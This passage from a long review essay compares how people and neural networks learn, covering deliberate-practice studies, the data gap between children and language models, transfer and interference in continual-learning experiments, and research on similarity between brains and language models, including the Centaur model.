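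Evidence from sport, however, counts against the idea that the earliest start is best. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, compared world-class adult athletes with athletes of the same age who had reached only national level. The world-class group had started their main sport later. They still began young by most people's standards, so the finding doesn't apply to starting at 40.

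The brain also has specialised areas. A small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy sight in one part of the visual field, and other areas don't simply take over. But no area can have evolved for tax law, so lawyers must be using areas that originally served other purposes, much as memory champions remember long strings of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing them along the route. Specialised areas therefore affect how people learn a new field, but it is hard to see how they would limit people to one or two fields.

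### What practice leaves unexplained

If hours were all that mattered, people who had practised equally would perform about equally well. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled studies of more than 11,000 people to test this in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*. They counted any structured activity meant to improve performance as deliberate practice. Differences in practice explained 26% of the variance in performance (a measure of how much people's results differ) in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and under 1% in professions.

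Ericsson and Harwell reply that this definition is too loose, because it lets in activities such as competitions. When they kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance. They then corrected for measurement error, which makes any relationship look weaker than it is:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share}}{r_{\text{practice}} \times r_{\text{performance}}}$$

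Here each $r$ is a reliability, which would be 1 for a perfect measure. Their corrected figure is 61%, which implies that the two reliabilities multiply to about 0.48, or roughly 0.7 each. Reliabilities that low are believable when adults are recalling how many hours a week they practised at age eight. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, accepts that measurement error explains some of the gap, but finds that much of it remains under a wide range of assumptions.

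Ericsson's original study compared 30 violin students at three levels of skill and found that the better groups had practised more. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated it with 39 students, using interviewers who didn't know each student's level. Practice still mattered a good deal, but much less than in the original, and practice hours no longer rose with each level of skill.

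Hours of practice therefore explain only part of the differences in skill. These studies don't show that minds are specialised, because they compare different people within a single field. Some people might learn everything twice as fast as others. They would outplay violinists with the same hours of practice, but they would also have time to master more fields, as the time explanation predicts. The differences that practice doesn't explain would be evidence for specialised minds only if fast learners of the violin were no faster than anyone else at chess or law. To test this, researchers would have to measure how quickly the same people learn several unrelated fields.

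### People who practise several things

The 2025 review by Güllich and colleagues comes closest to evidence about people who work in several fields. It covers data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, chess players and composers. The very best had usually practised more disciplines than those just below them. The differences were 0.51 standard deviations in sport, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music. World-class athletes had on average played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and Nobel laureates had two serious pursuits outside their own work. World-class athletes had also practised their main sport less than national-level athletes had.

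Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations, and each has a different bearing on why experts are narrow:

- People who try several disciplines are more likely to find the one that suits them best. This would support the idea that each mind is better suited to some fields than to others.
- Varied practice makes people better learners. This would be transfer, of the slow kind that a test straight after a short course could miss, and it would weaken the assumption behind the time budget.
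- People who spread their effort are less likely to burn out or get injured. This has little to do with either time or specialised minds.

We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, because nobody assigned future Nobel laureates to take up other pursuits. Selection could also explain the pattern. If rare talent can take someone further than any amount of practice, the very top will contain many exceptionally talented people who practised an ordinary amount, while the level below will contain many who got there by heavy practice. The best performers would then have practised less in their own field than those just below them, even if more practice helps everyone. Sutskever's story of the two programming students has the same weakness.

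A laureate who paints doesn't count as an expert in two fields. The review shows that early breadth is compatible with later mastery, but it can't show how many fields one person could master.

### More text, and less from each word

A network's training doesn't have to fit into a career. Meta's Llama 3, the model behind Patel's storage figures, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word on average, so for a person who reads 250 words a minute, day and night:

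$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{250} = 4.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ minutes} \approx 85{,}600 \text{ years}$$

That is 750 million hours of reading, or 75,000 times the 10,000 hours supposedly needed to become an expert in one field. Reading is not the same as practice, but a learner with this much material doesn't have to choose between studying tax law and bridge design.

People get far more out of each word. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates how much language people hear and read:

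| Person | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 6 million words | 60 million words |
| Adult of 20 | 30 million words | 400 million words, including books |

Llama 3 was trained on about 28,000 times as many words as the best-read of these 20-year-olds had encountered. Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, estimated that models receive at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children, and sometimes a million times as much.

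Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge try to close the gap by training models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, chose these limits because children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Researchers usually test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks".

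Models trained on about as much language as a child hears still generally do worse than people on these tests, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The comparison already favours the models, because some go through 100 million words ten times, for a total of a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. People can also tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version next to it.

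Frank suggests that children may learn from so little because evolution gives them a head start, because they can see and touch what words refer to, or because adults talk with them and simplify what they say. Simplified speech is probably not enough. Bazin and colleagues report that training models on transcripts of speech to children has mixed effects, and that putting easier material first doesn't reliably help. But transcripts don't respond to the learner, so these results don't rule out a benefit from conversation.

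A learner's knowledge depends on how many examples it gets and how much it learns from each. A network can have broader knowledge than a person even though it learns less from each example. This fits the idea that people are narrow because they don't have time to see enough examples.

### Would the fields help one another?

A single network that can answer questions about both tax law and bridges proves that one learner can have both skills, given enough data. But the network may hold two unrelated sets of skills, with neither having helped it learn the other. Its answers alone can't rule this out, because Kilov's archipelago of experts would give the same ones.

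Researchers could find out by training three networks of the same size from random weights. One would learn only from legal texts, another only from engineering texts, and the third from both sets together. The effect on law would be:

$$\text{transfer to law} = \text{law score}_{\text{joint}} - \text{law score}_{\text{law only}}$$

A positive result would mean that engineering texts had made the network better at law, although both networks had the same legal texts. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the joint network has to fit two fields into the same number of weights. The researchers could repeat the experiment with larger networks. If the joint network's disadvantage in law shrank, the likely cause was too few weights.

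The joint network has also trained on more text, so it may do better at law just because it has had more practice with English. To test this, the researchers would need a fourth network trained on the legal texts plus an amount of other text, such as recipes, equal to the engineering text. This network would serve the same purpose as the active control group in a study of brain training. If recipes helped with law as much as engineering did, the benefit came from practice with ordinary language, not from engineering.

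A further comparison would measure how much the engineering texts help with law. If the joint network does as well at law as a network trained on 10% more legal texts and no engineering, then the whole engineering library helped as much as those extra legal texts.

The value of training on another field would probably depend on how many legal texts the network had. A network with only a few could gain a lot from a related field, while one with millions could learn the law directly and gain almost nothing. Models trained on nearly everything mostly have enough data to learn each field directly, so they could be broad whether transfer between fields is strong or absent. In a field with hardly any data, a broad model would have an advantage over a narrow one if joint training helps when data are scarce, but not otherwise.

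## Do people and networks transfer differently when they learn the same task?

A tax lawyer and a language model differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. Giving people and networks the same task with the same examples removes some of those differences. If they still learn differently, the cause must be either the learner's design, including the rule by which it changes its connections, or what it knew beforehand. Adults bring decades of experience, while a new network usually starts with random weights. Researchers can separate the effects of design and prior knowledge by changing a network's design but not its data, or by training the same design on something else first.

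### One garden at a time

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had about 200 people plant trees in two virtual gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness. In one garden only leafiness determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only branchiness did. Participants weren't told this and had to learn it from what happened to 400 trees. Some had blocked training, with 200 trees in one garden and then 200 in the other. Others changed garden every 20 trees, every two trees or at random. Everyone was then tested on new trees without feedback, with the garden changing at random.

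Although the random group had practised switching, the people who had changed garden only once beat them by about half a standard deviation. The people who had changed only once did better even on trees that came straight after a change of garden. People in the random group were more likely to blend the two rules, judging every tree partly by leafiness and partly by branchiness.

A standard image network did the opposite. It learned both rules almost perfectly with random switching, but with blocked training its accuracy fell to chance after each change of garden. Researchers have known about such forgetting since 1989. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* describes how McCloskey and Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, which quickly disrupted what it had learned about adding one.

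Earlier knowledge explains part of the difference between people and the image network. Before the experiment, people arranged pictures of trees by similarity, and those who already sorted them by leafiness and branchiness gained the most from blocked training. To give the network a similar advantage, Flesch and colleagues trained a separate network to compress tree pictures into two numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. This training involved no gardens or rewards, so it taught nothing about the rules, but the two numbers came to represent leafiness and branchiness. When the main network received this information, it forgot less, though it still forgot a good deal.

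*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* changes the network's design instead, to reproduce both the benefit people get from blocked training and their confusion without it. The signal for each garden fades slowly, so when gardens switch at random, the previous garden's signal is still partly active and the network mixes up the two rules. The model also uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

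### When blocks hurt people too

Blocked training helps people only if each block contains a complete rule. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people saw coloured, moving dots. One key was correct for yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down, and the other key was correct for the two remaining combinations. Some people saw mostly one colour early in training and mostly the other later. The rule "press F for up" always works while the dots are yellow, but it is wrong for blue dots.

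By the end of training, 63% of the people who had restricted early practice of this kind scored above 65%, but only 16% did in the test, which mixed all four combinations. Small networks, like the people, learned only half of the rule. Almost all of them scored above 65% in training but none did in the test, and much more practice didn't fix this.

People and small networks also both learned best when the task gradually became harder. In the test, 60% of people trained this way scored above 65%, compared with 40% of those who saw examples of the same difficulties in random order and 30% of those who saw only hard examples. The order of training therefore affects people and small networks differently when they learn two separate rules, but similarly when they learn one rule with two parts.

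### Combining what the examples teach separately

Dekker, Otto and Summerfield tested whether learners could combine two rules. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (2022), people saw a coloured shape and dragged a pirate to the place where it belonged. In one version, colour might set the column of a grid and shape might set the row. People practised on nine of the 25 combinations and then had to place the other 16. (Russin and colleagues' grid of coloured animals has the same design.) In another version, one feature set the distance from the centre of a circle and the other set the direction.

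Someone who has learned where red things go and where crabs go can place a red crab without ever having seen one. In the second half of the experiment, 72% of people placed the new combinations better than chance, but only 11% of standard networks did. The 72% excludes 127 of the 605 people, who had done badly on the practised combinations. All the networks had learned the practised combinations well.

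The networks failed because many rules fit the nine examples, and only one of those rules gives the right places for the other 16. The researchers had given the networks separate outputs for moving across, up, outwards and around, so the parts of the right answer were available. But they lacked an inductive bias towards connecting each feature to one kind of movement.

Dekker and colleagues supplied that bias with a second set of weights that act as gates. All the gates start closed, and each opens when its input and output change together from one example to the next. For example, if the colour changes but the shape doesn't, and the correct place moves only sideways, the gate from colour to sideways movement opens and the gate from colour to vertical movement stays closed. The table shows the share of learners who generalised in the grid version.

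| Practice examples | People | Standard networks | Gated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one feature changes at a time | 75% | 0% | 83% |
| Both features change together | 34% | 39% | 52% |
| A whole row, then a whole column (or the reverse) | 81% | 2% | 81% |
| The same kind of row and column, in random order | 60% | 0% | 75% |

Across both versions of the task, 69% of gated networks generalised. The researchers changed the learning mechanism and kept the examples the same, so the networks' design caused the transfer in this case. This doesn't show that brains have such gates, because the researchers built them to reproduce the human results. Even so, the gated networks did much worse than people in one condition of the circular version.

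Practice on similar tasks can also produce this result, as it did in Russin and colleagues' network, which had no such gates. Adults have had relevant practice too. When Dekker and colleagues asked people to arrange the coloured shapes by similarity before training, 266 out of 476 laid them out in a grid. The gap between 72% and 11% could therefore come from the design of the brain, a lifetime of using maps and tables, or both.

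### Why shared weights both help and interfere

People and standard networks looked very different in the tree and pirate experiments, but *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found them much more alike. In task A, 305 people learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter place was always at a fixed angle from the summer place, such as 120° clockwise. People then learned six new plants (task B) and finally returned to task A. The angle stayed the same in task B for some people and changed by 30° or 180° for others. Each person had a matching network that received the same examples in the same order.

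In this A-B-A design, performance at the start of task B shows how much task A helped, and performance on returning to task A shows how much task B interfered with it. People and networks both did best on the new plants when the angle was the same, a little worse after a 30° change, and worst after a 180° change. But when they returned to the original plants, the 30° change did more harm than the 180° change. Networks in the 30° group applied the new angle to the old plants, while networks in the 180° group went back to the old angle without trouble. People showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

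The network is simple enough to show why transfer and interference go together:

$$y = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here $x$ has a 1 for the plant on the screen and a 0 for every other plant, and $y$ is the answer. Each plant therefore has its own weights in $W_1$, which don't change while the network trains on other plants, but all plants share $W_2$.

1. Training on task A adjusts $W_2$ so that it links each summer place with a winter place 120° further round.
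2. When a new plant appears, the network has to learn only that plant's own weights. $W_2$ already contains the angle, so task A helps with task B.
3. If the correct angle is now 150°, gradient descent changes $W_2$ to match.
4. The old plants' own weights are still intact, but their answers also pass through $W_2$, so they now come out at 150° as well.

A network with separate weights for every plant would avoid step 4, but it would also lose the benefit of step 2.

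It may seem odd that a change of 180° does no damage. The reason is that each answer consists of four numbers, two coordinates for summer and two for winter. Suppose an old plant has summer position $s$ and winter position $Rs$, where $R$ turns a position by the old angle. A new plant with summer position $t$ then needs the opposite winter position, $-Rt$. The dot product, which measures how far two answers point the same way, is

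$$s \cdot t + (Rs) \cdot (-Rt) = s \cdot t - s \cdot t = 0$$

because turning two positions by the same angle doesn't change their dot product. The old and new answers are at right angles, so what the network has learned is no use for the new plants. It learns slowly at first, develops a separate set of internal directions for them, and leaves the old set alone. After a change of only 30°, the two sets of answers overlap almost completely, and the network alters what it already has. Holton and colleagues found this when they examined the networks' internal activity. The two tasks used the same plane after a 30° change and perpendicular planes after a 180° change.

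This makes the distance between tasks precise, but the measure may not match people's judgments of how different two tasks are. "The same place, but on the opposite side" sounds closely related to the old rule, but for this network the two rules have nothing in common.

### Lumpers and splitters

The people whose angle changed by 30° fell into two groups, which the averages don't show. When they returned to the original plants, nearly half used the new angle and the rest went back to the old one. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, Charles Darwin's names for naturalists who merged species and those who divided them.

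The researchers produced both types in networks by changing only the size of the random starting weights. With very small starting weights, a network has almost no internal activity until training builds it up, so the activity comes to reflect the structure of the task. This is called rich learning. With large starting weights, every plant already produces its own distinct pattern of activity, and the network can reach the right answers with smaller changes. This is called lazy learning, and it works more like memorising each plant separately.

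In the table, 100% accuracy means an exact answer and random guesses would average about 50%.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy when the new plants appeared | 6 points | 21 points | 17 points | 43 points |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter place they never saw | 81% | 69% | 94% | 59% |
| Accuracy on summer places, which they had to memorise | 60% | 67% | 65% | 69% |

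Splitters remembered the summer places better than lumpers did, so lumpers weren't simply trying harder. Splitters were also better at recalling which half of the experiment a plant had first appeared in (90% versus 76%).

The rich and lazy networks had the same architecture and the same data, yet one kind transferred much more than the other. So when a person and a network transfer differently, we can't assume that architecture or data is the cause. The comparison is limited because brains have no known equivalent of the size of a network's starting weights, and because we can't tell from a single session of about 35 minutes whether someone who lumps plants also lumps languages or legal cases.

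### When separate modules help

If shared weights cause interference, one possible remedy is to give each task its own part of the network, called a module. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the plant task by comparing networks that had one group of 50 units with networks that had two separate groups of 25, one for each task.

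With large starting weights, the two designs did about equally well, because activity in the single group varied in enough independent ways to hold both tasks without much conflict. Modules helped most with small starting weights (the rich regime), where a network relies on the structure it has found. Activity there varied in fewer independent ways, so the tasks interfered more with each other, and the single group lost much of task A while the modular networks retained it.

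Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* that completely separate modules could remove transfer along with interference. Using separate modules also requires choosing the right one for each task. Korte and colleagues sent each plant to the right module, but Holton and colleagues gave people no sign that the task had changed, except that the plants were new.

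The two sets of experiments differ in one result. A 180° change didn't harm Holton and colleagues' networks, but it caused the single-group networks' largest loss of accuracy. Part of that loss reflects the size of the change, since using the wrong rule produces an error of 180° instead of 30°. But the single-group networks also used the new rule more often in that condition, which the larger error can't explain. The cause may be that their units were recurrent (they fed their activity back into themselves) and nonlinear. Nonlinearity alone is an unlikely cause, because Holton and colleagues found their main effects in a nonlinear network too. Similar tasks therefore don't always interfere more than dissimilar ones.

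### Repetition teaches answers and variety teaches the rule

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested how the data itself affects learning, in experiments with 530 people. On each trial, a person saw a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven numbers. One of these pictures also appeared in the middle, and the correct answer was the number three steps clockwise from that picture's position in the ring. People were not told this rule, but they could discover it or just memorise which number went with which picture.

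The researchers controlled how often pictures came up in the middle with a skew parameter, $\alpha$. If we rank $N$ pictures from most to least common, the probability of the picture with rank $k$ is:

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^{-\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ was 0, all pictures were equally likely, and people saw a new one on each of their 150 trials. When $\alpha$ was 4, people saw only three pictures, one of them on 139 trials.

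People in every group did about equally well in training, so the researchers used separate tests to find out what each group had learned. One test used new pictures, which people could answer correctly only by using the rule. Another showed practised pictures in the middle but left them out of the ring, so people had to answer from memory. The transformers, which use the same attention-based design as most language models, took equivalent tests with their weights frozen. Guessing would score 10%.

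| Learner and training | New pictures (rule) | Practised pictures (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no repetition | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, heavy repetition | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, no repetition | About 100% | About 10% |
| Transformers, heavy repetition | About 10% | About 100% |

The change from learning the rule to memorizing the answers came at an $\alpha$ of about 1 in both people and transformers. When half the trials were varied and half repetitive, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both the rule and the answers.

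Architecture also affected transfer. Feed-forward networks without attention, which took in the whole ring at once, and a type of recurrent network that read it one item at a time were trained on the same data. Both learned the training trials, but neither learned to use the rule on new pictures. In the transformer, one attention head linked each picture to the number three steps ahead, and another found the picture that matched the one in the middle and retrieved its number. People seemed to do something similar. When they had to uncover a blurred ring with the mouse, they usually went to the matching picture and then to its number. Attention makes this kind of transfer much easier but isn't essential, since other designs can learn in context under different conditions.

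The order of training also affected people and transformers differently. People who had varied trials before repetitive ones learned the rule better than people who had the reverse order, and were no worse at remembering answers. Transformers didn't benefit from either order. Those that began with varied trials lost the rule as they memorised answers, and those that began with repetition lost the answers as they learned the rule. The benefit to people of starting with varied trials is less certain than the effect of repetition, because no other comparison between training orders gave a significant difference.

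### From tiny networks to large models

The transformers in that experiment had two layers with one attention head each, and some of the other networks were even simpler. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same trade-off between rule and memory in transformers with up to ten layers, but they warn that greater scale and pretraining could change which one a model relies on. Strittmatter and colleagues mention an earlier study in which gradually increasing the difficulty helped small networks but not a deep one.

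The human experiments are small too. The dot task took about five minutes. A single short session leaves no time for consolidation during sleep, so it can't show how well people keep two tasks apart in the long run. These experiments probably underestimate how much people and networks differ in this ability.

The effect of example order on large models probably depends on how the models learn. Russin and colleagues' language models did better when the examples in a prompt were grouped, and later examples in a prompt can't overwrite earlier ones. Flesch and colleagues found that networks did worse when examples were grouped into blocks, but this disadvantage should apply only to fine-tuning a large model, not to prompting it.

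When training does change the weights, transfer depends on what the tasks have in common. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes models trained on progressively harder problems. In sudoku, practice on the hardest puzzles also kept improving performance on easier ones, so training could safely end with hard puzzles alone. In mathematics and coding, much less carried over from hard problems to easy ones, so ending with only hard problems risked losing the easier skills. This difference could not have been predicted just from how people respond to increasing difficulty.

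The mechanism in the plant experiment is more likely to apply to large models than its numbers are. Any network that reuses weights from an earlier task can benefit on the new task and, for the same reason, get worse at the earlier one, but a model with billions of weights has far more capacity to represent tasks separately. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a new refund policy that differs from the old one only in its deadlines. The model may learn the new policy quickly and then apply its deadlines to purchases that the old one still covers. Fine-tuning on Welsh poetry would probably interfere less with what the model learned about the old policy, though Korte and colleagues' results show that this isn't guaranteed. Including cases under both policies in the training data could help prevent interference, since standard networks in the garden experiment learned both rules when the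 examples alternated.

Developers usually train a model on varied text first and on narrower material later. That order helped people, but in the small transformers, the repetitive second stage erased the rule they had learned in the first. To test whether this also happens in a large model, developers could fine-tune copies of it on the same number of examples, with many repeats for some copies and few for others. They could then compare how well each copy follows a new rule given in a prompt.

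## Does similarity between brains and language models justify carrying findings across?

Researchers can give people and small networks the same short task, but they can't give a person the training of a large language model. They can instead show a person and a model the same sentences and compare the activity inside each. If the activity is similar, the model may seem to work like a brain, and if it does, findings about people should apply to it too. This would supply step 2 of the inference from people to networks, that the two are alike in whatever causes the human pattern.

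### Two ways to compare a brain with a model

Most of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Others come from electrodes on the brain's surface. The model's activity is a long list of numbers at each layer. No voxel corresponds to a particular unit in the model, so researchers need a comparison that doesn't match them one by one.

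Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. Researchers measure how far apart the responses to every pair of items are, once in the brain and once in the model, and then correlate the two sets of distances:

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\left(D^{\text{brain}}_{ij},\; D^{\text{model}}_{ij}\right) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j$$

Here is an invented example with three words:

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
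|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 3 |
| cat, van | 5 | 8 |
| dog, van | 6 | 7 |

The correlation is 0.93. In both systems the cat and the dog are close together and the van is far from both, although the van is slightly nearer to the cat in the brain and to the dog in the model.

The other method, an encoding model, is a regression from the model's activity to the recordings. For one voxel it is:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n$$

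Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the model's activity for a sentence, and researchers fit the weights $w$ on part of the recordings. They then use the regression to predict the voxel's response to sentences they had held out:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{\text{corr}(\hat{y},\, y)}{\text{noise ceiling}}$$

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.5, the brain score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes this version of the score, but many studies report the correlation alone or the share of variance explained.

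A network can get a high score more easily with an encoding model than with RSA, because the regression can give a few of the network's units large weights and most of the others almost none. A high score therefore means only that the right information is somewhere in the network's activity. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the ranking of vision models by similarity to the brain depends on which measure researchers choose.

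The best-fitting model can also be the wrong one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which object was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from each fitted model, so they knew which model was correct. The model that best fit these artificial judgements wasn't always the one that had generated them.

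### The case for a deep similarity

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their three main results. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, predicted the recordings best, and in one set it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better. Even transformers with random weights did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language, and that the transformer design may lead to brain-like computation.

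A broader version of the idea is that all good models converge on the same representations. Cats are more like dogs than like vans, so any system that predicts the world well has some use for a representation that puts cats near dogs. As systems get better at prediction, fewer representations are accurate enough, so the distances between items such as cats, dogs and vans should become more similar across systems. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* reports that some researchers see the correlations between networks and brains as evidence that networks converge on brain-like representations and algorithms.

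There is some evidence that brains and language models have similar representations. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations survived when the models' activity was compressed into fewer numbers, so they didn't arise just because the regression had many numbers to choose from. They were also specific to models trained on human language. But inferring similar algorithms from similar representations is a large step. A surveyor on foot and an analyst with satellite photographs would produce maps of London with the same distances, but they would map a new city in very different ways.

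The best evidence that the similarity matters comes from an experiment that removed it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, fine-tuned small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. The recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio programme. The method works like this:

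1. A small added component learns to predict the brain recordings from the model's activity.
2. Gradient descent improves this component as usual, but the direction of the change is reversed before it reaches the model's own weights.
3. The model's weights therefore move so as to make the brain harder to predict, while the ordinary loss on text keeps its language ability in place.

Control models went through the same training with the brain images in the wrong order, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove. Merlin and Toneva then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The models that had lost their similarity to the brain did worse overall than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but just short of significant for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter*. GPT-2 gave inconsistent results with the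 radio stories, where training had removed less of the similarity. Models trained to predict brain activity more accurately outperformed the controls in every setting, though in some settings the original model did better still.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Merlin and Toneva changed the similarity and observed the effect. It shows that brain activity and language ability draw on some of the same information. That isn't surprising, since activity in a reader's language areas presumably depends on grammar and meaning, and removing whatever predicts that activity from a model will remove some of both. A useful further control would be to remove an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't predict brain activity. If that reduced the model's language ability as much, similarity to the brain would have no special importance.

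### What else predicts brain activity?

The 2021 results have not held up well. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings, and Hadidi and colleagues extended the work to 45 models in April 2026.

Hadidi and colleagues first object to how Schrimpf and colleagues chose the held-out data. Brain responses a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. In one of the three datasets, people read passages of three or four sentences. The original analysis shuffled the sentences, so the regression could train on the first and third sentences of a passage and be tested on the second. To show how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It represents moments in the same passage as similar and moments in different passages as unrelated. With shuffled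 data, GPT-2 XL was not significantly better than this model on any of the datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the language-free model scored zero, and GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

The second objection applies even with whole passages held out. Some of what remains could come from very simple features, such as a word's position in the sentence and the number of words presented at a time. To find out how much, Hadidi and colleagues calculated:

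$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

$R^2$ is the share of variance in held-out recordings that a regression explains. Suppose the language model alone explains 3% of the variance, the simple features alone explain 2.5%, and the two together explain 3%. The language model adds only 0.5 percentage points to the simple features, so the simple features account for 2.5 of its 3 points, or 83%.

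| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's score due to the empty model, shuffled data | Share due to simple features, whole passages held out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading short passages (fMRI) | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| 5 people reading single sentences (electrodes) | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| 5 people listening to stories (fMRI) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For the short passages, the simple features include static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. The last row is less informative than the others because GPT-2 XL explained almost nothing in those recordings to begin with.

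Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights can carry this information. One of the network's calculations shifts the average of its values from zero to slightly above zero. Each word therefore adds a little to the total when researchers sum the activity across a sentence, so the total grows with the sentence's length. This lets an untrained network predict any voxel that responds more to long sentences.

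Finally, with whole passages held out, better next-word prediction no longer went with higher brain scores, unless the comparison included static word vectors.

Nastase, who studies brain responses to long stories, commented on a draft of this work in *Open reviews* (2025). He accepts the criticism of shuffled data but warns against applying it to the whole field. Most studies had already held out continuous stretches of data, and one with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording found that models that predicted text better had higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues limit their own conclusion to the three datasets. They also point out that activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so position isn't necessarily a nuisance variable.

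### Robust scores and little sign of shared computation

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (May 2026), Yang, He and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain, in largely the same places for all three languages.

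If a model and a brain process language through similar stages, early layers should best predict activity in brain areas that handle sound, and later layers activity in areas that handle meaning. Yang and colleagues found little evidence of this, as the pattern of prediction scores across brain areas hardly changed from layer to layer. Model activity that reflected a word's context didn't consistently predict brain activity better than static word vectors did. The scores also didn't track how well each layer predicted the next word or how much it compressed information. They conclude that the scores probably reflect information about words that the brain and the model both hold, and that the model preserves across all its layers. That would fit the convergence of representations, but it doesn't support the convergence of algorithms.

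Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a higher standard, with four tests:

- The model must predict held-out recordings better than controls such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time.
- Its pattern of similarity to different brain areas must match the pattern between one brain and another.
- Removing a particular kind of information from the model must harm predictions for the matching brain areas and not others.
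- The model must come reasonably close to how well brain recordings agree among themselves.

None of the models passed any of the four tests, but the tests may be too insensitive for this result to be strong evidence. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive correlation even before Jia applied the controls, whereas Yang and colleagues found clear positive scores. Jia also checked whether one brain recording could pass the second and fourth tests against another. In one dataset it passed on all nine measures, but in another, where the recordings came from different people, it passed on none. Since the tests failed to find similarity between human brains in that second dataset, a model's failure on the same data is only weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

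*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (June 2026) still found no agreed criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. So a forecaster can reasonably say that language models and brains hold some of the same information about words, but the evidence that they process it in the same way is weak.

### Centaur, a model fitted to human choices

There is a similar argument about behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote each person's session as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. The resulting model, Centaur, keeps all of Llama's weights fixed and adds new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

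Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people it hadn't been trained on. It gave a person's actual choice an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training (geometric means, calculated from the published losses). Centaur also did better than Llama on new versions of familiar experiments and on logical reasoning, which its training had left out. After the extra training, its internal activity also predicted brain activity better. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

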